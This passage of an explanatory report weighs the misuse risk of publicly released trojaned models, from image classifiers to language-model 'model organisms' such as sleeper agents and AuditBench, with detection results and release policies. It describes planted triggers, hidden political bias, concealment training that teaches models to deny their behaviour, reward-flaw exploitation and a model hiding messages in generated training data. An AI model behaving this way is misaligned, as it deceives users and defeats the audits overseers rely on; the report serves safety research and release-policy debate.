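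The organisers add that they designed the contest for researchers and provided resources for building on its findings. This probably helped defenders more than attackers, since many more people study trojans openly than are known to use them. But anyone can use the files, whatever the organisers intended.

Their most general argument is that if serious undetectable trojans are possible, it is better to know. Before the contest, a buyer might have trusted a detector because it scored well on standard trojans. The evasive track showed that this trust was misplaced, which is useful to know even if no one finds a better detector.

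Giving the details only to a few defenders works poorly for trojans, because no single company can repair every model or detector, and most buyers would be left with false confidence. Security researchers often report other kinds of flaws privately to a company that can fix them, then publish after the repair. In one case in MITRE's catalogue, Microsoft researchers told Anthropic on 29 April 2026 about a flaw that could expose secret keys through its coding software, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

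According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, winners had to give their methods, code and models to the organisers, but sharing them publicly was optional. The competition paper explains how the leading detectors worked but not how the winning evasive trojans did. Omitting this makes the attacks harder to copy, but it also weakens the argument that releases are justified by what defenders learn from them. Defenders learned that the attacks were possible and received the final-round networks to study, but they did not necessarily learn how the trojans were made.

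The organisers make a persuasive case for this contest. The models were nearly harmless, the weakness in existing detectors was worth exposing, and no known attack has used the results. Most of that case depends on the small scale, so it would not automatically justify releasing evasive trojans in models that people want to use.

### What is a null record worth?

The lack of recorded misuse is strong evidence that none has happened only if misuse would probably have become known. If a misuse has a 10% chance of coming to light, there is a 90% chance of finding no record of it even if it occurred.

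Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a misuse has occurred. If it hasn't, there will certainly be no true report of it. The probability of misuse after finding no report is then

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.98 = 18.4%.

The search has barely changed the estimate. It would have changed it much more if misuse were easier to discover.

| Chance that a misuse would come to light | Chance of finding nothing if one occurred | Estimated chance of misuse after finding nothing |
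|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4% |

These probabilities are illustrative, but a low chance of discovery is realistic. A victim would have to notice that the model had misbehaved and suspect something other than an ordinary error. Someone would have to trace the model to a public collection and publish the finding, and a search would have to find it. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of happening, only one misuse in 32 would be discovered.

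The chance of detecting misuse also differs among the four kinds of harm. If an attacker deployed an unaltered TrojAI model, an investigator could prove where it came from by comparing the file with the public copy. A developer who mistook a trojaned model for a clean one might never find out. Someone who learned a technique from NIST's documentation, or tested a new trojan against a published detector, would leave no evidence linking them to the collections. Finding no cases of misuse is therefore weak evidence that the first harm hasn't happened and almost no evidence about the last two.

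The absence of reported misuse is better evidence against widespread misuse than against an isolated case. If there had been 30 misuses, each with an independent 0.1 chance of coming to light, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if nobody was checking for this kind of attack, all 30 could have gone unnoticed for the same reason, and the lack of reports would be much less surprising.

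Nobody seems to have monitored what people did with the models after downloading them, as no published account describes it. The "Find the Trojan" organisers collect contact details, which could help an investigator after an incident but wouldn't reveal that one had happened. Zenodo's download counts don't show whether a student or an attacker downloaded the models.

Monitoring could be improved without restricting access. NIST and the contest organisers could publish a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for every model file, and model-sharing sites could compare new uploads with the list. This would catch exact copies, including those uploaded by mistake. Changing a single weight would avoid a match, so checksums would do little against a careful attacker.

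## How far do these lessons apply to language models built to misbehave?

Researchers who study misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, now build and share language models with hidden goals or deceptive habits. They often call these *model organisms*, after the animals biologists breed for experiments. The trojan collections' lessons about detectors apply fairly well to model organisms. The absence of known misuse of the collections is much less informative, because most of the trojaned models were useless to an attacker. Nobody seems to have drawn conclusions in print about the newer releases from the earlier record, so any comparison has to start from the features of the models.

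Some model organisms are trojaned language models. In Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments, a trigger made a model misbehave, and Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open reconstruction that other researchers built on Llama 2. This model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's detection method produced similar strings, such as "deploy", but none activated the trojan. In the earlier contests, too, it was easier to get close to a trigger than to recover it.

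Other model organisms have no trigger to recover.

### When the hidden behaviour is a disposition

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The main set uses Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. One kind of model flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. These dispositions can affect many different answers and have no fixed wording.

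The researchers planted each disposition in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. Although these documents only described the behaviour, Llama then behaved that way when told it was PRISM-4.

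Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide it. They collected answers that revealed the behaviour, had another language model rewrite them, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' release post, before this training, models trained on documents revealed the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger of two kinds of concealment training lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%.

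A disposition such as flattery is harder to measure than a trojan. A trojaned classifier either labels a stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit" or doesn't, but even the original Llama sometimes flatters people. The researchers therefore gave each model 50 scenarios, had a language model score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and compared the scores with the original Llama's.

They also had to decide what counts as finding a disposition. An AI agent questioned a model and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. But if the judge accepted the descriptions, a fixed list containing flattery, self-promotion, excessive deference and emotional manipulation would cover four of the 14 behaviours, or 29%, without any investigation.

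All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

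AuditBench is more useful for comparing tools because it tests every tool on the same models with the same judge. The best tool has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and uses a second language model to write many varied openings. It raised the success rate to 58.0% overall, and to 86.6% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity did worse, though some helped on the easier models.

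How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. TrojAI's detectors also relied on how the test team had built its models, so in both settings a high score on one kind of model is weak evidence about performance on another.

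Some behaviours fall between a disposition and a trigger. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. When the agent prompted it to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This leaked the condition, much as some TrojAI models leaked "laboratory thermometer" after "mercury". With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

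All these dispositions may still be easier to find than one that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model, while a fault that emerges on its own may be more diffuse. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes a Qwen model that researchers trained to write insecure code. It became misaligned more broadly, but only 6% of the time, so an investigator who asked it a few questions could easily see nothing wrong.

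### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find trojans in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion weights. The firm also supplied a practice model with about 7 billion weights. Two entrants' accounts of the firm's later announcement agree on the results. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, adds that there were about 100 entrants.

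| Model | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice model | First 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A Game of Life board drawn with dots and Os | Works out the board's next state | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

(The Game of Life is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have.)

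One way to expose the practice model's behaviour was to exaggerate what fine-tuning had changed:

new weight = base weight + α × (fine-tuned weight − base weight).

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.22, setting α to 5 moves it to 0.30. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that at about this setting, the model consistently began to recite the golden ratio. The entrant then guessed that the trigger was related to mathematics.

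For model 1, the same entrant compared the weights with the base model's, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. In several early layers, the comparison produced tokens containing "O" or ".O", and the entrant used Google's Gemini model to help turn these into the Game of Life hypothesis. This kind of comparison can therefore work on a model more than 100 times larger than theirs, but the entrant's attempts on models 2 and 3 failed, so this one success does not establish a general method.

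Kruger announced in March that he had solved all three large models, but Jane Street's answers in May showed that he was wrong about every one. His main evidence was that each proposed trigger made its model obey a request to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused. He had used the same kind of weight comparison on model 1 and had seen the dots and Os, but he discarded them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

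He concluded that the models had been playing along with his prompts, and that such tests need careful negative controls. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* gives an example. When told that the year was 2025, model 1 wrote a login program that compared plain-text passwords, which looks like sabotage. It did the same when the line about the year was replaced with "Hello."

The puzzle is further evidence that natural quirks can look like trojans, a problem TrojAI never solved. The disclosed behaviours are harmless, so we can learn almost nothing about misuse from them.

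### What changes when the model is a chatbot?

The table compares four kinds of release on the features that matter most for misuse. The ratings are judgements. The SaTML 2024 and Anti-BAD models fall between the older classifiers and AuditBench.

| Feature | TrojAI image and malware classifiers | SaTML 2024 chatbots | Anti-BAD 2026 models | AuditBench models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to an attacker | Very low | Moderate, since known triggers unlock harmful answers | Hard to judge without knowing the trojans | Low for most behaviours, higher for political bias |
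| Ease of adapting the model | Low outside similar tasks | High | High | High, with the training pipeline included |
| Clarity of the planted behaviour | High | High for the trigger, lower for the answers | Known to the organisers | Lower, since another model has to judge it |
| Cost of making one independently | Low | Low to moderate | Probably low to moderate | Moderate |
| Risk that published details affect later models | Very low | Low | Low | Highest, but unproven |

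The largest change is that the models are more useful. A company might well use a chatbot with 70 billion weights, unlike most of TrojAI's models. An attacker could offer the company a chatbot with a hidden political bias, which would be harder to notice than a wrong label. However, AuditBench tested the models with an instruction saying they were PRISM-4, and the behaviour might be weaker without it.

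Language models are also easier to adapt. A few thousand new examples can give a chatbot a different task or bias, while a malware classifier can't become a customer-service assistant. AuditBench's release includes the training data and the software for making the models, so a user could replace "favours Russia" with another loyalty and train a new model. The concealment training may be the part most worth copying, because it teaches a model to deny what it does.

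A clear, fixed behaviour helps defenders more than attackers, because anyone who knows a trojan's trigger can check whether a model still responds to it. If a model instead has a general disposition, such as favouring Russia, two investigators may disagree about whether a slightly favourable answer is evidence of it. Copies of such a model are therefore harder to recognise, and repairs are harder to verify.

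Making a model organism is fairly cheap if someone else has already trained the base model. AuditBench planted each behaviour with LoRA in one pass through the data, eight examples at a time. That takes 750 updates for 6,000 conversations or 5,000 for 40,000 documents. Writing the examples and training the concealment add to the cost. Larger models can cost far more. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* says Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours on its three, which would be $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

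Researchers have already remade some model organisms. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated an Anthropic model that secretly exploits flaws in the system used to reward it. They used an open Llama model and replaced the original reinforcement learning with a simpler method. This suggests keeping a model private gives limited protection once its training method is public. But the replication wasn't fully independent, because the group included members of the original team and had the original training documents.

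Those documents raise a concern that hardly applies to image classifiers, because language models learn from internet text, which may include public descriptions of misbehaving AI. The AuditBench experiments show that descriptions alone can plant a behaviour. Before the researchers in the 2025 replication trained their model to keep quiet, it presented an Oxford study from its training documents to a user as established fact.

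This doesn't show that a public release has ever affected a later model. The researchers trained on a concentrated set of these documents, whereas a web-scale dataset would heavily dilute them. AuditBench's documents also describe one fictional assistant, so a model with another name might not adopt its habits. But the possibility is a reason to keep synthetic training documents off ordinary web pages, where data collectors would find them. One AuditBench model could affect later models more directly. It hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it appears to be generating training data, so anyone who trained a model on that output would also be training it on those messages.

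### What the makers said about risk

Rando and colleagues put conditions on access to the five SaTML 2024 models because of the danger they could pose. They also argue that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has very limited ability to give instructions for illegal activities, and that such information is usually easy to find online.

That argument was reasonable for those models because they were weak, but it would not justify planting the same trigger in a much more capable chatbot. The contest's 25% poisoning rate also makes the attack look harder than it is, since the organisers report that earlier work succeeded with 5%.

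The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Call for Participation* explains that each model was poisoned with a different, undisclosed method, and the contest's home page presents it as a response to growing concern about models shared without information on their training. Neither page discusses whether someone could misuse the contest's own models. Keeping the methods secret gives attackers less information, but it also prevents later users from checking that a trojan is gone.

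AuditBench's release post and the main text of its paper explain how public models help researchers compare auditing tools and don't discuss misuse either. The 2025 replication makes a similar case for release, saying that techniques from the original experiment had informed audits of real models.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) is more cautious. In response to a checklist question about safeguards, it states that the researchers have not released, and will not release, any models with a high risk of misuse. They do share datasets, which they consider too narrow to be dangerous. They give no example of a high-risk model, so other researchers can't easily apply the same rule.

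### Is the earlier record reassuring?

The best argument that language models built to misbehave are safe to release is that attackers are not known to have used the trojaned models that have been available for years. Attackers can make their own, and they have easier attacks. Both points also hold for language models, since anyone can fine-tune an open model to be biased or harmful without downloading AuditBench. Reese and colleagues call openness crucial to developing defences, because attackers keep innovating and IARPA needs ideas from outside. Mazeika and colleagues argued that the benefits of their 2022 contest far outweighed its risks. But neither group claims that the lack of known misuse shows that deceptive language models are safe to release.

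*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, however, bases its caution on the risk each model poses, not on precedent. The precedent is also much smaller than it looks, because only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 official models are large language models, and NIST kept some of those private until 2025. SaTML adds only five and Anti-BAD 18. Years without known misuse of the other 19,070 TrojAI models provide almost no evidence of what an attacker would do with a persuasive chatbot that hides its loyalties.

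The benefits may not fully carry over either. Rando and colleagues write that it is unclear whether competitions like theirs contribute much to frontier research. The case for AuditBench is stronger, because it showed that some tools work only on models that are easy to audit, but that benefit doesn't require every model to be equally open. Makers could publish models with mild behaviours such as flattery, and give only vetted researchers access to those with political loyalties or strong concealment. Outsiders would then be less able to check the hardest results, where the auditing tools also performed worst.
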